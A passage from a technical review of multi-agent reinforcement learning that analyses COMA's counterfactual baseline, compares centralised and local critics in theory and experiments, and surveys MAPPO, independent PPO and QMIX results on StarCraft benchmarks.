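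The COMA experiments made the battles harder by limiting each unit's view to its firing range. Agents could attack only enemies already in range, so they lost the game's built-in command that moves a unit towards a distant enemy and attacks it. They also couldn't distinguish a dead enemy from one out of sight. A simple script, in which units run forward and attack one enemy at a time, won 98 per cent of battles on 5m with a full view but only 66 per cent with the limited one.

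Besides COMA, they trained four other actor-critic methods:

- *local V* and *local Q* are independent learners whose critics see only what the agent itself sees, and estimate the value of a history or of an action;
- *central V* has a critic that sees the true state and estimates its value;
- *central QV* learns both the value of the joint action and the value of the state, and uses the difference as the advantage.

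Each method had 35 training runs. The table shows the average percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Map | Script | Local V | Local Q | Central V | Central QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5m | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5w | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2d_3z | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

Most of the improvement came with the centralised critic. Moving from local Q to central QV added 27, 13, 19 and 20 points on the four maps, or about 20 on average. Replacing central QV's baseline with the counterfactual one added 4, 10, 6 and 8 points, or 7 on average. On 3m, the confidence intervals of central QV (83 ± 5) and COMA (87 ± 3) overlap.

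The first gain is not due to centralisation alone. The central critics were separate networks, while the local critics shared most of their layers with the actors. The central critics also received more training updates, one for every time step. Their input included the whole battlefield, which is an advantage even without the other agents' actions. Central V did not take actions as input and still beat both local critics on every map.

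Part of the second gain may come from more consistent estimates rather than better credit assignment. Central QV subtracts one learned estimate from another, and their errors may differ. COMA takes both terms from the same network, so an error that affects all of agent i's actions equally cancels out. When an agent always takes the same action, the baseline equals Q and COMA's advantage is zero. Its updates therefore shrink as the policies settle. Foerster and colleagues attribute COMA's steadier training, compared with central V, to this property.

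"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" also compares COMA's best runs with published centralised controllers that had a full view and the walk-and-attack command. COMA's best run won 95 per cent on 5m, where the controllers won 99 and 100. On 2d_3z it won 65 per cent, where they won 61 and 90. However, the best of 35 runs overstates COMA's typical performance. On 2d_3z it averaged 47 per cent, below the script's 63 per cent.

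### What the convergence proof assumes

Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges to a local optimum if the critic has a suitable form and learns fast enough compared with the actors. Since the baseline adds nothing to the gradient on average, they only need to analyse the ordinary gradient of the joint policy. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) credits them with extending the policy gradient theorem to several agents, but Peshkin and colleagues had already shown in 2000 that separate learners follow the joint gradient.

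The proof then writes the joint policy as a function of the state:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The left side depends on the state and the right side on the agents' histories. A robot may reach the same spot by two routes, see different things on the way and therefore act differently when it gets there, so no single π(a | s) describes its behaviour. Lyu and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the agents observe the full state, and show that otherwise a critic given only the state can bias the gradient.

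Even with full observation, COMA is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. In the Climb Game, the pair of actions worth 7 is a local optimum, so the proof does not rule out COMA stopping there.

### Noise from the other agents

Two analyses from 2021 seem to disagree about how much noise COMA's baseline removes. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared gradient estimates from an exact joint critic with estimates from exact local critics. They proved that the extra variance from using the joint critic is at most

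(n − 1) ε²B² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, ε the largest possible size of any agent's advantage, and B the largest possible size of ∇ log πᵢ. With COMA's baseline, the factor n − 1 disappears, so the limit no longer grows with the team.

Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the baseline holds the other agents' actions fixed at the ones they took. Agent i's advantage therefore depends on its teammates' particular actions and changes whenever they explore.

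Both analyses are correct, and the structure of the reward determines which matters more. In the counting example, COMA's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 however many agents there are, because the others' choices add the same amount to both terms. With ten agents, the ordinary advantage has ten times the variance of COMA's. In the Climb Game, however, agent 2's choice determines which of agent 1's actions is best, and COMA reduces the average squared advantage by only 6 per cent, from 214 to 201. Averaging over agent 2's actions as well would reduce it to 26.

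A centralised critic can compute that average exactly, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents and ten actions each, the other four have 10,000 combinations of actions. Xiao and colleagues therefore train an extra critic for each agent that takes only the agent's own action and shared information such as the state. To compute this critic's targets, they sample the team's next joint action, favouring combinations that the centralised critic rates highly. They expect this to steer agents towards cooperation, but the targets are then based on a better-coordinated team than the one that is acting.

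When Foerster and colleagues tried critics that broke the problem down by agent, they found that the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the size of the critic, was holding the method back in larger teams.

### The best possible baseline

COMA weights agent i's alternatives by how often the agent takes them. Kuba and colleagues derived the weighting that minimises the variance:

b* = E[ Q ‖∇ log πᵢ‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log πᵢ‖² ]

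Both averages run over agent i's own actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. An action counts for more if taking it would change the policy's parameters a lot, as rare actions usually do. Computing the gradient for all of a network's weights would take a lot of computation, so in practice the method uses the gradient with respect to the scores in the network's last layer, one per action.

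In their example, an agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and these are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.7, so the agent's rare third action gets an advantage of 88.3. The optimal weights are about 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, which gives a baseline of 43.7 and a value of 56.3 for the third action. The variance of the gradient falls by about a third, from 1,020 to 673. (Kuba and colleagues give the first figure as 1,015.)

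The optimal baseline cannot remove the noise from other agents' actions. In the Climb Game with uniform policies, all of an agent's actions change its scores equally strongly, so COMA's baseline is already optimal and the average squared advantage stays at 201.

Kuba and colleagues added the optimal baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent version of PPO, and reported steadier training and better results for both. The effect on the gradient varied widely. With PPO, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell from 0.0667 to 0.0220 on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, but only from 0.3365 to 0.3064 on a simulated running robot controlled by six agents.

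### Learning the reward instead of the value

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, blame COMA's difficulties with larger teams on its critic. The critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates, so the targets change as it learns. Their method avoids this problem by learning only the team's immediate reward. Each agent then adds up its difference rewards over the rest of the episode and uses the total in place of the return. Castellini and colleagues report large gains over other policy gradient methods, particularly with more agents.

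They also argue that this leaves the average gradient unchanged, as COMA's baseline does. But their proof treats later states as unaffected by the agent's present action. Suppose an agent's first action leads the team either to a room where it earns 10 whatever anyone does, or to a room where it earns nothing. The agent's difference reward is zero in both rooms, so it gets no credit for choosing the better one. COMA does give this credit, because Q for the first action includes the reward that follows.

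### COMA in later benchmarks

COMA has done badly in most later comparisons. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, it had some of the lowest returns on most tasks. It scored −204.31 on covering landmarks, where an independent actor-critic scored −134.43. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, COMA scored 1.16 and the independent actor-critic scored 26.34. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage had very high variance.

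They also ran the Climb Game for 25 rounds per episode, where the best possible total is 275. COMA averaged 185 over five runs, with a reported spread of 48.99. Only one combination of outcomes gives these two numbers, with one run ending on the pair worth 11, three on the pair worth 7 and one on the pair worth 5. Independent Q-learning averaged 195, which corresponds to two runs on the best pair. With so few runs, neither result is evidence that COMA helps with the game's central difficulty.

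Zhao and Xie put COMA's advantage into the same PPO-based training as its competitors, so the methods differed mainly in how they computed the advantage. On eleven StarCraft maps, COMA won between 0 and 7 per cent of battles, while MAPPO won between 39.8 and 99.5 per cent.

Tuning seems to explain part of this. On the map 3s5z, Zhao and Xie report a win rate of 0.5 per cent for COMA, but Papoudakis and colleagues measured a return of 18.90, close to the best method's 20.39. This map was the only task in their benchmark on which COMA was competitive, and it was also the StarCraft map on which they had tuned every algorithm.

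COMA's learned critic is a more likely reason that it does so much worse than MAPPO than relative overgeneralisation, which Zhao and Xie mention as a possible cause of COMA's failures. MAPPO's critic needs to learn only one value per state, whereas COMA's must learn how the value changes with every agent's action, and any errors directly affect the advantage. Relative overgeneralisation could explain why COMA misses the best solution, but not the gap between the two methods, because with exact critics their advantages have the same average effect on an agent's policy, as in the Climb Game.

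The counterfactual baseline can still be useful when combined with other baselines. Zhao and Xie mix it with the value of the state and with a third baseline, which averages over the actions of a group of agents that the critic treats as closely linked. On the map 5m_vs_6m, agents trained with the mixture won 87.0 per cent of battles, compared with 78.1 per cent when the counterfactual baseline was left out and 0.9 per cent when it was used alone.

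## Centralised and local critics compared

In COMA's experiments the centralised critics beat the local ones, but they also had separate networks, more updates and a view of the whole battlefield, so the effect of centralisation by itself remained unclear. Lyu and colleagues analysed this effect first in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and then in a longer paper that also covers critics with access to the true state. They proved that, when both are fully trained, a centralised critic gives each actor the same average update as a local critic, with at least as much noise.

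### The same update on average

Let h stand for the histories of all the agents and a for their actions. A centralised critic learns Q(h, a), the expected return given what all the agents have seen and are now doing. Agent i's local critic learns Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the expected return given only that agent's own history and action. Both learn from the same team reward. The local critic cannot separate cases that differ only in what the others have seen or done, so it settles on their average:

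Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

Once a critic has converged, each of its values equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected next value. For fixed policies and γ below 1, each critic's equation has exactly one solution. Averaging the centralised critic's equation over the other agents' histories and actions gives the local critic's equation, so the averaged centralised values must equal the local values.

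The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by zᵢ = ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on agent i's own history and action. The average update with the centralised critic is therefore

E[ Q(h, a) zᵢ ] = E[ E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ] zᵢ ] = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) zᵢ ]

The first step splits the average into an inner average over the other agents, with zᵢ fixed, and an outer average over agent i. The second step replaces the inner average with the local value. The last expression is the average update with a local critic.

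The theorem compares actors of the same policy class, and assumes that both critics are exact for the current policies and that the actions are sampled from those policies. It does not cover MADDPG, because MADDPG's updates follow the critic's gradient with respect to the agent's action and use the other agents' stored actions.

Because the two kinds of critic give equal gradients, a centralised critic will not train agents towards behaviour that only a central controller could carry out, and it cannot prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the Climb Game, action 1 starts with the same low average value under either critic, and the separate actors in the 50-run comparison settled on the pair of actions worth 5 in both cases.

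### At least as much noise

Since the two updates have the same mean, their variances differ only through their mean squares. For a single policy parameter,

Var(centralised) − Var(local) = E[ zᵢ² × Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) ]

The right side is the variation in the centralised value that agent i's own history and action do not explain, weighted by zᵢ². Neither factor can be negative, so the centralised critic's updates are at least as noisy as the local critic's. The gap is zero if the other agents' histories and actions make no difference to the value. Kuba and colleagues derived the gap separately and gave an upper bound that grows with the number of agents.

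The 2021 proof applies the inequality to every entry of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is wrong because the off-diagonal entries can be negative. The later version applies it only to the diagonal entries, which are the variances.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the *Morning Game*, based on the breakfast example of Peshkin and colleagues. One agent picks the food, the other picks the drink, and both receive the reward in the table.

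| | Agent 1: pickles | Agent 1: cereal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: vodka** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: milk** | 0 | 3 |

If both agents choose at random, agent 1's local critic values cereal at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. The centralised critic gives 3 or 0 for cereal, depending on the drink, with a variance of 2.25. For pickles it gives 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.25.

If agent 1's only parameter is its probability of choosing cereal, currently ½, then z is 2 for cereal and −2 for pickles. With the local critic, the updates are 3 and −1, which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. With the centralised critic, they are 6, 0, 0 and −2, which have the same mean but a variance of 9. The formula gives the same difference in variance, 4 × (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 5. Agent 1 therefore needs 2.25 times as many samples with the centralised critic to estimate its gradient with the same precision.

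Subtracting the average value, 1, as a baseline removes all the variance from updates made with the local critic, but leaves those made with the centralised critic with a variance of 5. COMA's counterfactual baseline lowers that only to 4.

The centralised critic's values are more precise because they account for the drink, but agent 1 cannot see the drink when it chooses the food, so the extra precision is noise for the actor. This result goes against the common intuition that more precise values make learning steadier.

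A learner can avoid this noise by averaging the centralised critic's values over both drinks, rather than using the value for the drink agent 2 happened to pick. For cereal, the average is 1.5, exactly the local value. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of averaging as a reason to use centralised critics. The variance theorem does not cover this averaging, and an exact average over many agents' actions takes too much computation.

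Some critics fall between the two extremes. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses critics that receive the states and actions of only those agents that affect agent i's value. If both kinds of critic are unbiased, the partial critic's gradients have lower total variance than the fully centralised critic's.

### Noise from what the others have seen

The other agents' observations also add noise to a centralised critic's values. Suppose two agents each see a random bit and choose 0 or 1. An agent earns r if its action matches the other's bit and −r if it doesn't. Neither agent can do better than guess, so a local critic values every action at 0. A centralised critic takes both bits as input, so it values an action at r half the time and −r the other half, a variance of r².

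*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* turns this into the Guess Game. The team earns 10 if both actions match, 0 if one does and −10 if neither does. Each agent also has a third action that earns a certain 5 if both take it, which is the best that separate agents can do. Agents with local critics reliably learned to take this action, whereas those with a centralised critic were less stable. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 increased the instability, and larger batches of data reduced it. Larger batches average out noise, so this is evidence that noise was the cause.

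### Small tasks with both kinds of critic

Lyu and colleagues then compared the critics on several small standard tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method. Both critics used histories rather than the true state.

In *Dec-Tiger*, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. If both listen, the team gets −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the episode. The team gets 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. If only one agent opens a door, the team gets 9 if it is the treasure door and −101 if it is the tiger's.

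Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a prearranged door on the first step, which earns −15 on average. Agents with local critics did better. Listening is worthwhile only if the agents use what they hear carefully. If each listens twice and then opens the door more likely to be safe, guessing when the two sounds disagree, the team averages −16.2, which is worse than not listening. If each opens a door only after hearing the tiger on the same side twice, and otherwise listens again, the team averages about 5.2 over three steps.

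Lyu and colleagues explain that noisy updates keep changing the policies, so the agents rarely open the right door together and listening never looks worthwhile. This explanation fits the payoffs, but the centralised critic also learned from a larger input, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

In *Cleaner*, two agents earn a reward of 1 for each new cell they visit in a maze with two separate paths. They should split up, but with a centralised critic both learned to take the longer path. Local critics were also more reliable in two navigation tasks, Antipodal and Cross, and in Find Treasure, where one agent must hold a door open for the other. Some runs with the centralised critic never reliably reached the best solution, though these tasks have no inferior equilibrium where the agents could get stuck.

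In *Capture Target*, two agents on a grid must land on a moving target at the same time, and each agent's view of the target is unreliable. As Lyu and colleagues enlarged the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, the centralised critic fell behind. They attribute this to noise from the partner's observations, which they say is the only thing a larger grid increases. But a larger grid also gives the centralised critic more to learn, because the number of joint agent positions rises from 256 to 20,736.

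The centralised critic did not help in Move Box either, where agents settled for the near goal with both kinds of critic. The two critics performed about equally well in most other tasks, including Go Together, Merge, predator-prey, pushing small boxes with two or three agents, and three easy StarCraft maps. This result is expected if the two critics give equal average gradients, but also if the tasks are easy with either critic.

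### A critic that sees only the true state

MADDPG and COMA popularised critics that use the true state instead of the agents' histories. A state is usually shorter than a history, and its value is easier to learn. However, the actors must choose actions from their histories, and a critic that ignores those histories can give them the wrong gradient.

Lyu and colleagues give an example with a single agent, a barista, who does not know whether a customer wants tea or coffee. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. Suppose we extend the example so that the barista can also ask, which reduces the reward by 0.2 but ensures that the customer gets the right drink. Asking then earns 0.8, while serving without asking earns 0 on average.

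Suppose the barista currently asks in only 10 per cent of episodes. In 100 episodes there are 110 decisions, of which 100 come before any question and 10 come after one. The state, the customer's preference, is the same before and after the question. A critic that sees only the state therefore uses the average over all 110 decisions as the value of what follows a question. Its value for asking, x, satisfies

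x = −0.2 + (10x + 45 − 45 + 10)/110

The 45s count the right and wrong guesses, and the last 10 comes from the drinks served after a question. The solution is x = −0.12, which is below the value of 0 for guessing, so the gradient makes the barista ask less often. With a cost of 0.2, the critic rates asking above guessing only if the barista already asks more than a quarter of the time.

The general proof uses two joint histories that give the same probability distribution over states but lead the agents to behave differently afterwards. The histories have different values. Averaging the state-only critic's values over the possible states gives the same number for both, so that number must be wrong for at least one of them.

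As another example, suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger always listen twice and then open a door, so two-thirds of their decisions in any state are to listen. A state-only critic has no information about how many times they have already listened, so its value implies an average of three rounds of listening instead of two. It values the first listen at −18.175 instead of the correct −16.175.

The error can be much larger. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9, but the state-only critic still gives −18.175. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for the correct value, which leaves out the cost of the extra listen.)

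State-only critics can also be noisier. If the barista serves tea without asking, a critic that sees the preference gives 1 or −1, while a critic based on the barista's history always gives 0. Lyu and colleagues prove that whenever a state-only critic is unbiased, its gradients are at least as noisy as those from a critic that uses all the agents' histories.

Amato calls state-only critics unsound for partially observable tasks in general. These critics do little harm when an agent's latest observation contains nearly all the information it needs to act. In the StarCraft battles, for example, distant units that an agent cannot see rarely affect its best action. Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with different critics on several of these maps, and the state-only version did best on most of them, which may explain why the bias went unnoticed for so long.

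In Move Box, agents trained with the state-only critic reached the far goal, which agents trained with history-based critics had missed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the state-only critic's bias happened to push the agents out of a local optimum, which is not a reliable fix. In a recycling task where two robots had to pick up large items together, the robots did not learn to do so with any of the critics.

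### Adding the state without the bias

A critic can use the state safely if it also keeps the histories. The value Q(h, s, a) then depends on both, and averaging it over the states that are possible given the histories recovers the correct value:

Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ]

The average gradient is therefore the same as with the other two critics that use histories. In the barista example, such a critic has separate values for the situations before and after the question, so it assigns asking a value of 0.8 whichever drink the customer wants.

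The gradients are noisier, though, because the state varies in ways that cannot be inferred from the histories. When the critics are exact, the variance with a local critic is no higher than with a centralised critic that uses histories, which is in turn no higher than with one that uses both histories and the state.

Since the state adds noise without changing the average gradient, its benefit must come from making the critic easier to train. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), which developed the idea for a single agent, describes the state as a ready-made feature. A critic that sees only a history must learn to summarise it, and a large part of that summary is the probability of each state given that history. The true state is one random draw from that distribution, and the paper conjectures that any other draw would work as well.

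In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a critic that used both the state and the agents' histories matched the others on most tasks and usually did better on complicated or strongly partially observable ones. In predator-prey, it clearly beat critics that used only one of these inputs, especially late in training. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a critic, combining the true state with beliefs that the agents form from their histories.

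Irrelevant inputs can still slow the critic's learning. Amato notes that in tests of MAPPO, a critic given hand-picked features from the state and the histories could perform best, since it did not have to learn which information to ignore.

### While the critics are still learning

Both theorems assume exact critics, and the best argument for centralised critics is that they get closer to exact values. In the Morning Game, a centralised critic receives a reward of 3 every time it trains on cereal with milk, so it learns the value after a few samples. A local critic receives 3 on some rounds and 0 on others and has to average them.

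The local critic's average also goes out of date when the partner learns, as it did in the XOR game, whereas the centralised critic's four values stay correct. MADDPG loses this benefit in the actor's update because it uses stored actions. If the learner instead uses actions sampled from agent 2's current policy, its average update is immediately in the right direction.

In longer tasks the centralised critic's values also go out of date, but Lyu and colleagues expect it to be less biased during training because its targets are steadier. They describe the choice of critic as a trade-off between the bias of an imperfect critic and the variance of the actor's updates.

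The results do not settle whether steady policy updates or accurate value estimates matter more. In the 2021 experiments, local critics were often more robust, and the researchers concluded that steady policy updates seemed more important than steady value estimates. The critic they later recommended has the noisiest gradients in theory but performed well, which suggests that learning accurate values mattered more than avoiding noise on the harder tasks.

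A centralised critic's input grows with the number of agents, while a local critic's can stay the same size, and similar agents can share one local critic. Lyu and colleagues advise using local critics if there is no simulator for centralised training.

### Teammates the learner does not control

A more recent result seems to contradict the variance theorem. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which the learner controls only some of the agents. The others follow fixed policies that the learner may not know, and the mix changes between episodes. During training, the critic can use the histories of either the controlled agents or the whole team. The paper proves that both choices give unbiased advantage estimates and that adding the other teammates' histories can lower the variance.

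In their analysis the learner estimates the return from a sampled episode and subtracts the critic's value V as a baseline. Let Q be the expected return for the action taken, given everyone's histories. Subtracting V changes the part of the variance that comes from the uncontrolled teammates' histories by

Var(Q) − Var(Q − V) = 2 Cov(Q, V) − Var(V)

The centralised baseline reduces variance when the correlation between Q and V exceeds σ_V / (2σ_Q), where σ_V and σ_Q are their standard deviations across the teammates' histories. It therefore helps if this particular action tends to have a high expected return for the same teammate histories as the policy overall, and if V does not vary much more than Q. The comparison assumes that the centralised and local versions use equally noisy estimates of the return, as they do with full sampled returns.

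In one example, a team of two controlled and four uncontrolled agents earns 1 at each step if all six choose the same number, 0 or 1. The four uncontrolled agents share one type, picked at random for each episode. One type chooses 0 with probability 0.9, and the other chooses 1 with probability 0.75. The controlled pair chooses 0 together 80 per cent of the time and 1 together otherwise.

When the pair plays 0, the reward is 1 with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the teammates are of the first type and 0.25⁴ = 0.004 if they are of the second. A critic that has no access to the teammates' histories subtracts 0.296 in both cases, and the advantage has a variance of 0.221. A critic that can identify the type from past actions subtracts 0.525 for the first type and 0.067 for the second, which reduces the variance to 0.124.

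If the controlled pair plays 0 only 20 per cent of the time, the result reverses. The first type is now the worse partner for the policy overall but still the better one for playing 0, so the baseline moves in the wrong direction. The variance rises from 0.221 to 0.265. (McAlinden and colleagues give 0.281, but their own terms add up to 0.265.)

The two results are compatible because the critic has a different role in each. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the critic's Q replaces the return. A centralised Q varies with the partners' behaviour, which a local Q averages out. In McAlinden and colleagues' analysis, the critic is a baseline for the sampled return. The return already varies with the partners' behaviour, so a baseline that also varies with it can cancel some of that variation.

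Suppose agent 1 in the Morning Game learns from the actual reward minus a baseline. The reward for cereal is 3 or 0 whichever critic supplies the baseline. There are no observations, so both critics give V = 1, and the updates have a variance of 5 with either one. The local critic no longer has lower variance. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that practical implementations, including their own pseudocode, use sampled rewards in this way, r + γV(h′) − V(h). Their variance theorem is therefore a weaker guide to how such learners behave than it first appears.

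Lyu and colleagues compare the variance of the whole policy gradient, and their inequality always holds for exact critics. McAlinden and colleagues compare the variance of the advantage for one history and one action, where the inequality can go either way. They conjecture that the baseline usually helps on average, because it works best for the actions the policy takes most often, but they have not proved this or derived the effect on the policy gradient.

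Their experiments support the conjecture. They tested two existing algorithms for this kind of teamwork: MAT, which is based on a transformer, and POAM, whose agents learn models of their teammates. In the six-agent game, both settled on a nearly deterministic policy sooner when the critic used everyone's histories. In Stag Hunt, where agents can catch hares alone but need a partner to catch a stag, both learned faster with that critic. It also gave MAT higher returns alongside all four types of teammate, significantly so for three of them in statistical tests.

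In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, POAM did significantly better with the fuller critic, whichever of the five types of teammate it played with, but MAT showed no significant difference. The significance tests count each pairing of a learner's training run with a teammate's run as a separate observation. Pairings that share a run are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

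## Larger tests in StarCraft, infrastructure upkeep and language-model teams

On small tasks, fully trained centralised and local critics give each actor the same average update, and either can perform better in practice. Larger tasks might favour the centralised critic, because there is more to learn and each agent sees a smaller part of the task. Researchers have tested this mostly in StarCraft battles, and more recently in the upkeep of engineering systems and in teams of language models.

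### Clipping each agent's update

Most of the large comparisons use PPO, which collects a batch of experience and passes over it several times. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. The actor maximises

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

where A is the action's estimated advantage and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.5. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.6 and brings nothing beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.4.

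In *independent PPO* (IPPO), each agent's advantage comes from a critic that receives only that agent's observations. MAPPO uses the same update, but its critic also receives information about the whole team. Neither critic takes actions as input. In both methods, similar agents usually share one actor network and one critic network, so even IPPO pools the agents' experience. Both methods compute advantages largely from sampled rewards and use the critic as a baseline, so the theorem that updates are noisier with a centralised critic does not apply directly.

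### Independent PPO against MAPPO

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) gave each unit in a battle its own agent, whereas earlier StarCraft research had mostly used one controller for the whole army. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent PPO matched or beat methods with centralised training on several hard maps. They took their figures for MAPPO from the anonymous manuscript that had just proposed the method. When they gave their own critic the full state, results on hard maps became substantially worse.

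Yu, Velu and colleagues then tuned both methods in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, and MAPPO's disadvantage disappeared. The table shows the median percentage of battles won in each study.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
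| 5m_vs_6m | not reported | not reported | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| MMM2 | not reported | not reported | 86.7 | 90.6 |
| 27m_vs_30m | not reported | not reported | 69.5 | 93.8 |

On corridor, MAPPO went from winning no battles to winning all of them. This change was far larger than any difference between the two critics in the later study. On all 23 maps in that study, MAPPO with its best critic input did at least as well as independent PPO, but it led by more than four points only on 27m_vs_30m, the map with the largest team.

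Performance depended partly on the critic's input. The game's global state leaves out details specific to each agent, such as its identity and which enemies it can attack, and a critic given only this state did poorly on harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations made the input very large and worked badly with many agents. Yu and colleagues got the best results by combining the global state with the agent's own observation and removing duplicate information.

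They also found that the learner should not reuse its data too often. With 15 passes over each batch, MAPPO consistently learned worse policies than with 5 or 10, most clearly on MMM2 and corridor. Splitting the batch into four parts made MAPPO fail on every map they selected for that test, while leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. Values of ε above 0.2 often hurt the final result, and 0.05 made learning slower but steadier. Scaling the critic's targets to a standard range never hurt.

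Both groups suggest that smaller policy changes help by limiting non-stationarity. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO performed poorly on all six maps without clipping, and that lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. This is evidence that clipping does more than slow learning, but neither group measured how much the agents' environments changed. Clipping also stabilises PPO with a single agent, where there are no other learners, so its benefit here may not come only from limiting non-stationarity.

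Clipping limits each agent separately, so the changes still compound across a team. If 27 agents each raise the probability of their own action by a factor of 1.2, the probability of their joint action rises by a factor of about 137.

The centralised critic helped more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards as input. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, independent PPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04, and the gap grew with each added player.

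Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, also found that results depended on the task. In a game where each of two agents knew the other's destination but not its own, most independent learners scored below MAPPO, but an independent Q-learner with memory matched it. In Pong, where both players see everything, independent Q-learning won more of its games than MAPPO or MADDPG. The researchers used default settings throughout, so tuning might change the ranking.

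### Battles that a timetable can win

The close results in StarCraft are weak evidence about hidden information, because many of the original battles hardly test it. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their identity and the current time step. Such an *open-loop* policy can't react to anything on the battlefield. If a battle always starts the same way and every action has a fixed effect, some predetermined sequence of joint actions is optimal, and each agent can follow its own part of it.

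Open-loop MAPPO agents, which choose actions by timestep without observing the battle, did as well as agents with full observations on 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z and bane_vs_bane. They also won many battles on 27m_vs_30m, though far fewer than agents with full observations. Open-loop agents trained with either MAPPO or QMIX learned good policies on all maps except 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

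Those four maps are the better test of whether agents need a centralised critic when they have to react. In the study by Yu and colleagues, MAPPO led independent PPO on them by only 1.6 to 3.9 points. MAPPO had a large lead on only one map, 27m_vs_30m, where agents can win many battles by following a timetable. The centralised critic may therefore help there more because the team is large than because its members have a limited view.

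According to Ellis and colleagues, hidden information also matters for coordination only when one agent sees something relevant to another's choice that the other cannot see or infer. In the original battles, units see further than they can shoot and start close together, so each usually sees the enemies it might attack.

The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle. It gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2. Open-loop policies failed on every map. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, and QMIX was generally somewhat better than MAPPO. All the methods won about half the battles between equal teams and very few when 20 units faced 23. Each result comes from three training runs.

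SMACv2 also has a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. Six units fight five, and agents no longer receive information about which attacks are possible. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these maps when all agents could see every enemy in range, but did badly when only the first could. Giving each of the other agents a ½ probability of seeing the enemy hardly helped. Ellis and colleagues did not test independent PPO in this version, so the experiment does not show whether a centralised critic helps with this kind of hidden information.

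### Conventions that new partners break

Agents that train together can succeed by learning a shared habit instead of watching each other. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. The team's reward is proportional to the number of correct predictions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. The agents learned with independent PPO and did not share parameters.

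Some agents were "blind", meaning they received no observations. They scored 8.94 with a recurrent network and 9.23 without one, close to the 9.97 and 9.59 scored by agents with observations. The blind agents had learned to act so predictably that they did not need observations. When fixed agents replaced two of the four, the scores of every type of team fell to between 4.04 and 4.80.

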